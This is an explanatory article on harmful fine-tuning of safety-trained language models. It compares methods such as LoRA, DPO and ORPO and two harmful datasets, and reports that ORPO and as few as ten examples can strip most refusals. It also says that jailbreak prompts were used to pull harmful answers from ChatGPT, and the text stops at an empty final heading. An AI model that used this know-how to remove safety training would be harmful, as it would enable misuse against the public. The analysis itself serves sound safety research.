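# Does the dataset or the fine-tuning method determine how harmful a language model becomes?

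## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what could determine its result?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended that result. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, called weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them towards a particular behaviour, using much shorter training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model safe, but anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune it too, and a small set of examples can be enough to undo the developers' work.

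Researchers disagree about whether the damage depends more on the number, content and quality of the training examples or on the training method. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on four safety-trained models and contains a strong claim for each side. It calls harmful fine-tuning "misalignment" and the later repair "realignment". "Harmful fine-tuning" is clearer because "misalignment" has several wider meanings in the field.

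### Safety training and refusals

A pre-trained model can write a very wide range of text, including much that nobody wants from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The paper describes the later stages of training as selecting the wanted behaviour from what the model already knows and can do.

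Safety training is selection of this kind. It teaches the model to answer ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones, often with a short apology. Developers use different methods, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of their four models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on a mixture of helpful, safety-related and borderline examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Google trained Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with that second model. Zhipu trained GLM-4 in a similar way, with human annotators labelling its answers to tricky questions. Mistral AI puts little emphasis on safety techniques for its 7B model.

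In rough outline, further training can undo a model's tendency to refuse because that tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learnt, and nothing prevents those weights from changing. Developers filter some dangerous material out of the pre-training text, but the model retains what it learns from the rest and is later trained to decline harmful requests. Training it on new examples in which harmful questions receive full answers shifts the weights back towards answering. Zhang and colleagues looked for the habit of refusing inside Gemma 2 using the logit lens, a technique that translates a network's intermediate states into the tokens those states make most likely. When they gave the model a harmful question before any harmful fine-tuning, words of apology emerged in the later layers. This result comes from a single question, so it illustrates the idea more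 than it establishes it.

Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and afterwards the model answers harmful questions even when they are asked plainly. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and uses a specially worded prompt to get around the model's refusal.

### Attack or accident

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive modification, separates malicious tampering from accidental tampering. In malicious tampering, someone chooses the data and method to remove a model's restrictions. In accidental tampering, a developer adapts a model for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers in a particular firm's style, and weakens its refusals as a side effect. Earlier work that the paper reviews found that a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, and that even benign training data can destabilise them.

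Access to the model's weights also matters. An attacker can train an open-weight model in any way, because its files are public. Customers of a closed-weight model can only submit examples to the provider's fine-tuning service, where the provider can screen them.

The accidental case shows that harmful content is not the only source of damage, though the data could still matter in subtler ways. It also shows that intent is a poor guide to causes, because the weights change in response to the examples and the training objective, regardless of what the person running the job intended.

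### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

A fine-tuning method has two parts: an objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, and a choice of which parameters may change. The most common objective belongs to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers word by word. For a question $x$ and a given answer $y$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

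Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability that the model, with trainable parameters $\theta$, assigns to the answer's $i$-th token given the question and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. So training pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to produce. When a safety-trained model is fine-tuned on a harmful answer, those are presumably the tokens where the answer first diverges from a refusal.

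The loss rewards only imitation of the given answer and has no term for answers the model should avoid. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed what this can lead to in an experiment unrelated to attacks. They took a public dataset in which people had marked one of two answers as better, trained a small model on only the better answers, and tracked the probability of the worse ones. The worse answers became more likely along with the better ones, because the model was learning the dataset's general style, which both kinds of answer shared.

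In harmful fine-tuning, SFT makes refusals less likely only indirectly. It raises the probability of the tokens in the harmful answer, and because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, the total probability of the other tokens falls.

### Which parameters change

Full-parameter training can change every weight in the model. It is the most flexible option and requires the most computing resources. Each fine-tuned version is a complete new copy of the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion parameters (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*).

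Their alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition, an adapter. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. Take one such matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (A fixed scaling factor on $BA$ makes no difference to the idea.) Suppose $W_0$ is 1,024 by 1,024 and $r$ is 8. The full matrix has 1,048,576 entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 16,384, or about 1.6% as many. The price is that the change to $W_0$ can no longer be just any matrix. It has to be one built from eight patterns. Hu and colleagues' bet was that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change of this sort, and on the ordinary tasks they tried, LoRA did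 about as well as full training. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was, and at the end one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and discard the adapter as a separate object.

Three of the other methods in the comparison are relatives of LoRA in spirit, and one sentence or two will do for each:

- QLoRA trains LoRA adapters on top of a frozen model whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits each. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, report that this brings the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model down from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48.
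- AdaLoRA spends its adapter parameters unevenly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, score parts of the update by their importance during training and prune the low scorers, so that some matrices end up with a higher rank than others.
- IA3 adds no matrices at all. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, train three vectors per block of the network that turn some of its internal signals up or down, which makes IA3 the lightest touch of the four.

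### Training on pairs of answers

DPO and ORPO change the training objective. Both are forms of preference fine-tuning, in which each example holds a question $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and training makes the model favour $y_c$ over $y_r$. In safety training the chosen answer is the safe one, and harmful fine-tuning swaps the labels so that the unsafe answer is chosen.

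DPO (direct preference optimisation), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs a yardstick: a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any answer $y$, write

$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for the shift on that answer. It is positive if the model in training finds the answer likelier than the reference does, and negative if less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between two shifts:

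$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference model.

With $\beta$ set to 1 and a copy of the starting model as the reference, both shifts begin at 0 and the DPO loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.06 if the chosen answer becomes sixteen times as likely while the rejected one stays the same. It also drops to 0.06 if the rejected answer becomes sixteen times less likely while the chosen one stays the same, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts. A model trained with DPO on harmful pairs can therefore learn to stop refusing without learning to answer.

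Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to follow a round of SFT, and when no suitable SFT model exists, they first train the reference model on the chosen answers. Zhang and colleagues instead used the unmodified safety-trained model as both the starting point and the reference. Their harmful DPO runs therefore had no earlier stage of imitating harmful answers, and the reference was usually a model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests.

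ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) needs no reference model. Hong and colleagues define its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; x, y_c) + \lambda\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, so ORPO is plain SFT when $\lambda = 0$. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from being at a disadvantage.

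Unlike DPO, ORPO has an SFT term that directly trains the model to produce the harmful answer. Suppose that for some harmful question the harmful answer has a per-token probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.8. The odds are 0.25 and 4, and the preference term, before weighting, is 2.83. If training only lowers the refusal's probability to 0.05, the preference term falls to 0.19 and has little further effect. The SFT term stays at 1.6 per token and keeps raising the probability of the harmful answer until the model produces it. *RainbowPO* (2024), which fits a family of such losses into one framework, also lists the SFT term and the missing reference model as the points where ORPO differs from DPO.

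A difference in results between ORPO and DPO could have more than one cause. A difference between ORPO and SFT is easier to interpret, at least in principle, because their losses differ only in the preference term.

Zhang and colleagues compared six methods, which cover only some combinations of loss and trained parameters. For example, they did not run ORPO on all the weights or DPO through IA3. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3 all use the SFT loss and differ in what they train, though AdaLoRA adds a small penalty that keeps its matrices close to orthogonal. DPO and ORPO use their own losses and train LoRA adapters of the same rank as the LoRA runs. They also ran full-parameter SFT as an extra check.

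### Scoring the result

Zhang and colleagues measure how harmful a model becomes with an unsafety score, which is the share of harmful test questions, from 0 to 1, to which the model gives an answer judged unsafe. There are too many answers for a person to read, so the labelling is done by three judge models, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Two of them, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, are Meta models built for this job, and the third is OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o mini. An answer counts as unsafe when at least two of the three judges label it unsafe.

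If the answers to four questions get three, two, one and zero unsafe votes from three judges, the first two answers count as unsafe because they have a majority, and the score is 0.5. The real test set has 1,900 questions. Llama 3.1 scored 0.3511 on it before any harmful fine-tuning, which corresponds to 667 unsafe answers.

Majority voting reduces the effect of any single judge's quirks, but it does not remove errors that the judges share. Zhang and colleagues labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 84% of them. That is good enough to tell a large effect from none, but differences of a few hundredths call for caution. The score also depends on the mix of questions. Hate speech supplies 484 of the 1,900 questions and financial advice 56, so a change in the hate speech score moves the total far more than an equal change in the financial advice score.

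The score is also a simple count, so a vague unsafe answer weighs as much as a detailed one. Hossain and colleagues' measure instead grades each answer on how specific and convincing it is. Many other papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, often after wrapping each request in a jailbreak prompt. These scores cannot be converted into one another.

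### Four candidate causes, and two claims

If one harmful fine-tuning run yields a score of 0.8 and another 0.4, what could account for the gap? There are four obvious candidates.

The number of examples is the easiest property of a dataset to state and to vary. Their content is much harder to describe. The term dataset "quality" is common in papers, and it can mean that the answers are relevant to the questions, that they resemble one another, that they cover many kinds of harm, or that someone checked them by hand. These properties can conflict. When all the answers follow one pattern, the dataset is consistent but lacks variety.

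The third candidate is the fine-tuning method, which includes both the objective and the choice of parameters. The fourth is the starting model. The four models in the 2026 study differed widely in safety before fine-tuning. Gemma 2 scored 0.02, GLM-4 0.25, Llama 3.1 0.35 and Mistral 0.53, so the same final score can mean a large loss of safety in one model and a small loss in another. Models may also differ in how well their refusals withstand training, which the starting score may not reflect.

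These factors can interact. Extra examples might make one method more effective but have no effect on another, and a method might work only on models whose refusals were already weak. The data also depends partly on the method, because preference fine-tuning needs a rejected answer for every question and SFT doesn't use any.

After repeating their experiment on a second harmful dataset, Zhang and colleagues write that the size and quality of datasets "play a crucial role" and that ORPO is effective on both datasets. Elsewhere they call ORPO the most effective method.

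These claims can both be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that method M scores 0.8 on one dataset and 0.6 on another, while method N scores 0.5 and 0.3. M scores higher on both datasets, but the data also matter, because both methods score 0.2 lower on the second dataset. The claims would conflict only if one of them were that its factor matters more than the other, and which factor matters more depends on the alternatives being compared. In this example, changing the method shifts the score by 0.3 and changing the dataset shifts it by 0.2. If N were replaced with a method that scored only 0.05 below M on each dataset, the dataset would matter more.

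The paper does make comparisons of this kind. Its limitations section calls the data "equally critical" to the method. One appendix describes the uniformity of the examples as "a dominant factor", and the next names ORPO's objective as "the key factor". Supporting any of these claims would require runs that vary one cause and keep the other three fixed. The change of dataset altered both size and content, since the first set, MisQA, has 390 questions and the second, Shadow Alignment, has 100 with different content, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

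## Do two harmful datasets produce different results?

The two datasets produce modestly different results. Zhang and colleagues report an average unsafety score of 0.52 after training on MisQA and 0.44 after training on the Shadow Alignment dataset, over the same four models and six methods. They attribute the difference to the size and quality of the data. That may be right, but the whole gap could also come from the kinds of harm each dataset covers, since nearly half of the test questions fall in categories that only MisQA contains.

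### Where the examples come from

Both datasets derive from a list of uses that OpenAI's policy forbids. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that people share online, took 13 scenarios from the policy, including fraud, hate speech and financial advice. It assembled 30 questions for each scenario to measure how well jailbreaks work. Zhang and colleagues reused all 390 questions for MisQA.

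To get harmful answers, they sent ChatGPT the questions together with jailbreak prompts from the earlier study, then picked one of the several answers to each question by hand. Each example also has a safe answer that declines the request. (The main text says that the plain questions, sent without a jailbreak, were a source of *unsafe* answers, which looks like a mistake for *safe*.) They then checked the examples manually and removed false positives, presumably answers that weren't actually harmful.

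*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started from the same OpenAI scenarios. The researchers used an instruction similar to the one in *Do Anything Now* to ask GPT-4 for questions it would refuse to answer, and kept 11,692 after removing repeats. An older OpenAI model, which was more likely to answer sensitive questions, wrote two answers to each. The researchers chose machine-written answers partly because they are cheap and partly because they are more predictable than human writing. They expected this to make it easier for a model to learn from the answers without damage to its other abilities.

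That left far more pairs than they wanted, so they grouped similar questions into clusters within each category and sampled from the clusters to keep the selection varied. They built training sets of several sizes this way. They also read through the set of 100 pairs to check that every question had a meaningful answer, and lightly corrected the grammar. Zhang and colleagues used a set of 100, with ten pairs in each of ten categories.

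So the two datasets have closely related questions but different kinds of answers. MisQA's answers come from a chat model that needed jailbreak prompts to overcome its refusals, while Shadow Alignment's come from an older model that answered without them. Yang and colleagues also filtered the questions for variety, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept every question and selected among the answers.

Both datasets include some mild questions. Legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation, three of the categories on OpenAI's list, make up 30% of Shadow Alignment and 23% of MisQA. One sample question that Yang and colleagues print is a request for an investment strategy to beat inflation. A safety-trained model probably already answers many questions like this, so training on them may do little to weaken its refusals.

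### The shared test set

Zhang and colleagues scored every model on the same 1,900 questions, collected from four public benchmarks: XSTest, AdvBench, SafeBench and Do-Not-Answer. They removed questions that were too close in meaning to the fine-tuning data, then used GPT-4o to sort the rest into MisQA's 13 categories, plus one for questions that fit none of them. They dropped that extra category and any category with fewer than 50 questions, which left ten categories.

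| Category | Test questions | MisQA examples | Shadow Alignment examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 484 | 30 | 0 |
| Illegal activity | 288 | 30 | 0 |
| Fraud | 256 | 30 | 10 |
| Privacy violations | 192 | 30 | 10 |
| Physical harm | 190 | 30 | 10 |
| Malware | 162 | 30 | 0 |
| Health consultation | 132 | 30 | 10 |
| Pornography | 73 | 30 | 10 |
| Legal opinion | 67 | 30 | 10 |
| Financial advice | 56 | 30 | 10 |
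| Economic harm, political lobbying and government decisions | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 1,900 | 390 | 100 |

MisQA covers all ten tested categories, and Shadow Alignment covers seven. Of Shadow Alignment's 100 examples, 30 are in categories that the test leaves out, so it has 70 examples in tested categories, compared with MisQA's 300.

To remove near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues compared the test questions with the "fine-tuning data", but they don't specify whether this means MisQA alone or Shadow Alignment as well. If they checked only MisQA, some test questions may closely resemble those in Shadow Alignment. That would tend to raise Shadow Alignment's score, so it can't explain why the score is lower.

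### How large the gap is

Before any harmful fine-tuning, the four models gave an average of about 547 unsafe answers out of 1,900, a rate of 0.29. The average rose to about 988 after training on MisQA and about 836 after training on Shadow Alignment, so the Shadow Alignment total is 15% lower. Training on Shadow Alignment added 289 unsafe answers, just over a third fewer than the 441 added by training on MisQA.

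Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "0.52 against 0.44" will probably conclude that the datasets are nearly equivalent. The number of added unsafe answers is a better measure of the effect of training, because the models would have given roughly 547 unsafe answers without any harmful training.

Zhang and colleagues also report averages on both datasets for three of the methods. The last column of the table below compares the increases over the untuned baseline.

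| Method | MisQA | Shadow Alignment | Difference | How much smaller the rise is with Shadow Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 31% |
| LoRA | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 36% |
| QLoRA | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 30% |
| All six methods | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 34% |

For AdaLoRA, IA3 and DPO, the paper reports only that Shadow Alignment had a slight effect. The overall average implies that these three methods had a mean of about 0.36 on Shadow Alignment, compared with 0.43 on MisQA.

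The overall difference is smaller than the differences for ORPO and LoRA because it is an average that includes many runs where fine-tuning had almost no effect. For example, IA3 left Gemma 2 at 0.02 even with MisQA, so Shadow Alignment couldn't have a smaller effect. ORPO, by contrast, raised Gemma 2 from 0.02 to 0.80 with MisQA and to 0.54 with Shadow Alignment, a difference of 0.26.

The second decimal is not very reliable here. Zhang and colleagues' averages for the six methods on MisQA have a mean of 0.528, which rounds to 0.53 rather than 0.52, so the overall difference may be closer to 0.09.

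Could the gap be an artefact of the automatic scoring? The judge models disagreed with human labels on 16% of a sample, twice the size of the gap, which sounds bad. But errors that affect both datasets equally make a gap look smaller. Suppose the judges wrongly flag a share $a$ of safe answers and miss a share $b$ of unsafe ones. If the true share of unsafe answers is $p$, the recorded score is

$$a(1-p) + (1-b)\,p = a + (1 - a - b)\,p.$$

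When two models have the same error rates $a$ and $b$, the difference between their recorded scores is the true difference multiplied by $1 - a - b$. If both error rates were 0.16, a recorded difference of 0.08 would correspond to a true difference of about 0.12.

This holds only if the judges are equally accurate on both groups of models. They may not be, because a model trained on Shadow Alignment learns to imitate an older model's prose, and the judges might miss harm more often in that style than in ChatGPT's. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 answers from an unmodified model and 100 from a harmfully fine-tuned one, but they do not give separate error rates for the two datasets. They also report one score for each combination of model, method and dataset, with no estimate of how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Still, the gap is probably real, because the averages for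 ORPO, LoRA and QLoRA all differ in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

### The missing categories

Yang and colleagues left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of their training data so they could test whether a model would answer questions about kinds of harm it had never trained on. This design suited their experiment, but it causes problems when others use the same data to compare datasets. Zhang and colleagues describe Shadow Alignment's categories as similar to MisQA's. All ten are also in MisQA, but the three that Shadow Alignment lacks supply 934 of the 1,900 test questions (49%).

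Let $g_{\text{out}}$ be the difference between the two datasets' scores (MisQA minus Shadow Alignment) on those 934 questions, and $g_{\text{in}}$ the difference on the other 966. The overall gap is their weighted average:

$$0.08 = \frac{934}{1900}\,g_{\text{out}} + \frac{966}{1900}\,g_{\text{in}} \approx 0.49\,g_{\text{out}} + 0.51\,g_{\text{in}}.$$

If the two datasets scored the same on the categories they share, $g_{\text{in}}$ would be 0 and $g_{\text{out}}$ would have to be about 0.16. As an example with invented numbers, suppose MisQA scores 0.52 on every category, while Shadow Alignment scores 0.52 on the shared categories and 0.36 on the ones it lacks. Shadow Alignment's overall score would then be the reported 0.44, and the choice of categories could explain the whole gap without any other effect of dataset size or quality.

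The published averages also fit other splits. If $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ are both 0.08, the missing categories do not explain the overall difference. If $g_{\text{out}}$ is 0.20, then $g_{\text{in}}$ is about −0.04, and Shadow Alignment is the *more* harmful dataset in the categories that both cover.

A shortfall of 0.16 would require the effects of harmful fine-tuning to spread imperfectly from one kind of harm to another, but there is good evidence that they spread easily. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 200 questions from the three missing categories. Before harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with between 0% and 25.5% of the questions. After training on 100 examples from the other categories, they complied with 98% to 99.5%. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, also found that training on a single harmful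 topic makes models more likely to answer questions on other harmful topics.

However, a result of 98% or more leaves almost no room for a shortfall to appear. Yang and colleagues also trained much more heavily than Zhang and colleagues, updating all of a model's weights and making several times as many passes over the data. Their test questions came from the same generator as their training questions, which should make it easier to generalize to a new category than to four unrelated benchmarks. In the 2026 runs, Shadow Alignment reached only 0.61 with the most effective method, so some categories could score well below others.

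There is also some direct evidence that datasets covering more topics do more harm. Gong and colleagues found this for very harmful datasets. Yang and colleagues varied the number of training categories from two to ten on one Llama 2 model, keeping the total at 100 examples, and the average harmfulness score rose by about 11%, from 0.0138 to 0.0153. The test questions always came from categories absent from training, so the result suggests that breadth modestly increases harmfulness but doesn't show how much examples from the tested category would increase it.

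The categories also overlap. GPT-4o assigned each test question to one category, but a question about a financial crime could reasonably go under fraud or illegal activity. Some of Shadow Alignment's fraud examples may therefore train a model to answer test questions labeled as illegal activity, which would reduce the shortfall.

The missing categories would have to explain a larger difference in the runs where harmful fine-tuning worked best. To account for all of it, the shortfall would have to be 0.22 for LoRA, about 0.29 for ORPO, and about 0.52 for ORPO on Gemma 2. Refusals collapsed so readily across categories in Yang and colleagues' experiment that a shortfall of 0.52 seems unlikely, though 0.16 seems possible. Tentatively, the most likely explanation is that the missing categories widen a gap that also has other causes.

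Averaging Zhang and colleagues' scores over only the 966 shared questions would give $g_{\text{in}}$ directly, without training another model. They have scores for each category but publish them as radar charts rather than as numbers.

### What else differs

The most visible remaining difference is size. Zhang and colleagues made the same number of passes over each dataset, so a model trained on Shadow Alignment processed about a quarter as many examples in total and presumably received about a quarter as many weight updates. A low score could therefore come from too little variety or too little training. Neither explanation looks strong for LoRA, because its scores on MisQA had levelled off by 65 examples, fewer than Shadow Alignment contains.

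The source of the answers could affect the results. A jailbroken ChatGPT may write longer or more explicit answers than an older model, or repeat phrases from the jailbreak prompts, and a model trained on those answers could learn to do the same. Isolating this effect would require training separate models on the same questions, each with answers from a different source. Zhang and colleagues changed the questions along with the answers, so their comparison does not isolate it.

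Shadow Alignment has no refusals, so Zhang and colleagues generated 100 safe answers to use as the rejected responses for the preference methods, DPO and ORPO. If these refusals differ in style or length from MisQA's, they could change the results for those two methods. But they can't be the main cause of the overall gap, because LoRA and QLoRA never use the refusals and their scores still fall by 0.11 and 0.08.

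The models may also have seen some of the material before. Zhang and colleagues left existing harmful datasets out of their main experiment for this reason, and used Shadow Alignment only as a comparison. *Shadow Alignment* dates from 2023, before the release of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Earlier exposure could push the score in either direction, because a developer might have trained the model to refuse those questions, or the model might have learned the answers in pre-training. MisQA only partly avoids this problem, because its answers are new but its questions also come from a 2023 study.

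### What "size and quality" could mean here

Zhang and colleagues make their claim about size and quality when summarizing their results on the two datasets. On average, MisQA did more damage than Shadow Alignment with these training settings and this test set. The averages don't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets also differ in content.

The passage doesn't define "quality", and its possible meanings favour different datasets. Yang and colleagues tried to measure it by having two people score 100 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 for diversity and quality, and their paper describes the result as high-quality training data. If quality means variety and careful checking, Shadow Alignment is arguably a high-quality dataset, yet it has the lower score. If quality means that the examples resemble one another, a property that Zhang and colleagues link in an appendix to greater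 harm, then the clustering that made Shadow Alignment varied would have lowered its quality. If quality means a good match with the test questions, MisQA is better, largely because it covers three more of the tested categories.

A further run on 100 MisQA examples, ten from each of the ten categories in Shadow Alignment, would narrow down the explanation considerably. It would use the same training settings, and both datasets would be scored on the 966 shared questions. Size, number of updates and coverage would then be equal. Any remaining gap would have to come from the wording of the questions, the answers or the refusals, and for LoRA and QLoRA the refusals would not be a factor.

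## How many harmful examples does it take?

Ten harmful examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The number needed varies a good deal with the fine-tuning method, and some methods do little damage with any number that researchers have tried. Dataset size is therefore a weaker explanation for the gap between MisQA (390 examples) and Shadow Alignment (100 examples) than those totals suggest.

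### Early tests with small datasets

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then asked each model 330 harmful questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

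| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about as many harmful answers after ten examples as after a hundred. Llama 2 needed more than ten, but its score did not rise between 50 and 100. (A different kind of training can even work from a single prompt.)

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of dataset sizes on a larger Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. With no harmful examples, the model answered 0% of their 200 test questions. It answered 93.0% after fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after both 500 and 2,000.

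Going from 50 examples to 100 raised the number of questions answered by only about 13. That gain may not be due entirely to the larger dataset, because the researchers describe checking and correcting only the set of 100 by hand. Beyond 100 examples, the measure has almost no room to rise, so it can't show whether a model trained on 2,000 examples gives worse answers than one trained on 500.

These results are from 2023, and both teams used supervised fine-tuning on models that are now old. They show that a small dataset can be enough, but not that it is enough for every method.

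### The curves for six methods

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with all six of their methods. They took between 1 and 30 examples from each of MisQA's 13 categories, for datasets of 13 to 390 examples. Datasets of every size therefore covered all the categories. They published the results as curves without the underlying numbers, so only the shapes are available for most sizes.

With LoRA, the unsafety score rises sharply at 13 examples and is stable from 65 onwards. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about which models this applies to. They write in their introduction that 13 examples significantly compromise Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, but they also include Mistral in their results section. Mistral had less room to get worse because its refusals were weak to begin with. Gemma 2 is the clear exception, because LoRA raised its score to only 0.09 even with all 390 examples.

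Harmfulness rises more gradually with AdaLoRA and ORPO, and ORPO ends up producing the most harmful model of any method. IA3 and DPO have little effect at any dataset size. According to Zhang and colleagues, harmfulness levels off before 30 examples per category with every method.

The effect of adding data therefore depends on the method. With LoRA, the first 13 examples matter far more than the last 300. With ORPO, the score keeps rising over much of the range. With DPO, the size of the dataset might seem irrelevant, and even 390 examples produce an average score of only 0.42, compared with 0.29 for the untuned models.

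### Can size explain the gap between the datasets?

LoRA's average score is 0.11 lower with Shadow Alignment than with MisQA. The difference in dataset size alone should not cause this gap, because Shadow Alignment has ten examples per category and LoRA's curve on MisQA levels off before that point.

Counting only the examples in tested categories doesn't change this, because Shadow Alignment has 70 such examples and a MisQA set of 65 examples has 50.

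Dataset size is a more plausible explanation for ORPO, whose average score is 0.14 lower with Shadow Alignment. ORPO's curve rises more slowly, so 100 examples may not be enough to reach its maximum. But the results for individual models suggest that size explains only part of this gap, and perhaps only on one model.

ORPO's score on Gemma 2 is 0.26 lower with Shadow Alignment than with MisQA. The average gap over all four models is 0.14, so the gap on the other three must average about 0.11. LoRA's gap on those three is similar, averaging between 0.12 and 0.15 if its Gemma 2 score with Shadow Alignment stayed between the original 0.02 and the 0.09 it reached with MisQA.

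On Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4, the gap is at least as large for LoRA, which had enough examples, as for ORPO, which may not have. Something other than dataset size must be lowering LoRA's scores, and it probably lowers ORPO's too, which could explain ORPO's whole gap on these three models. On Gemma 2, where ORPO's gap is more than twice as large, a shortage of examples is still a plausible cause.

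One weakness in this argument is that LoRA, which levelled off at 65 *MisQA* examples, might need more from Shadow Alignment, where many of the questions are mild. More examples might then raise the score, but the datasets would still differ because of their content. Yang and colleagues also built sets of 500 and 2,000 examples from the same source. Training LoRA on those would show whether its score rises above the 0.48 it reached with 100.

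### Examples, passes and updates

A larger dataset usually also means more training. A model goes through its data in batches, and the training program updates the weights once per batch. With $n$ distinct examples, $e$ passes over the data and $b$ examples per batch, the number of updates is

$$U = e\,\lceil n/b \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At five passes over each dataset, Zhang and colleagues' models processed 1,950 examples with MisQA, counting repeats, and 500 with Shadow Alignment. With a batch size of 10, chosen here only for illustration, that would be 195 updates against 50.

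Their curves for dataset size have the same problem, because runs with more examples gave the model both more variety and more updates. ORPO's gradual climb could reflect either one. LoRA levelled off at 325 examples, counting repeats, so too little training probably doesn't explain its gap either.

Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 results are ambiguous in the same way. The run on ten examples took only five updates and the run on 50 took 25, so the rise from 50.0% to 80.3% could come from the extra examples or the extra updates.

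In another experiment, Qi and colleagues varied only the number of passes through the training examples. They used ten conversations with no openly harmful content, which trained the model to act as a completely obedient assistant. After three passes, 7.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the test questions received the most harmful grade. This rose to 49.1% after five passes and 87.3% after ten. For Llama 2, the rate rose from 54.2% to 72.1%, then fell to 68.2%. So whether ten examples are enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo depends almost entirely on how many times the model is trained on them. With 100 openly harmful examples, by contrast, the number of passes made little difference.

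Yang and colleagues' experiment allows a rough test of adding distinct examples without adding updates. Each batch could hold all 100 examples, so one pass over either 50 or 100 examples produced one update. Doubling the examples raised the share of answered questions from 93.0% to 99.5%, with no extra updates if both runs made the same number of passes. The effect of more distinct examples was small, at least when the share was already close to 100%.

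A fair test would vary the two quantities separately. All the examples would come from one dataset and cover the same categories in the same proportions:

| Distinct examples | Passes | Examples processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 100 | 19.5 | 1,950 |
| 390 | about 1.3 | 500 |
| 390 | 5 | 1,950 |

If the amount of training is what matters, the two runs that process 1,950 examples should score about the same as each other and higher than the other two. If variety is what matters, the two runs with 390 distinct examples should score highest. All four runs would need the same batch size and the same learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Each run would also need several repeats, since chance can shift a score by a few hundredths.

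Even this design has a complication, because a model that sees the same 100 answers almost twenty times may memorise them and get worse at answering anything else. Qi and colleagues suspect something similar happened when they trained for longer on a harmless instruction dataset and the harmfulness rate did not keep rising. Variety may also matter more for other kinds of data, such as flawed advice, than for direct answers to harmful questions.

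### Number or proportion?

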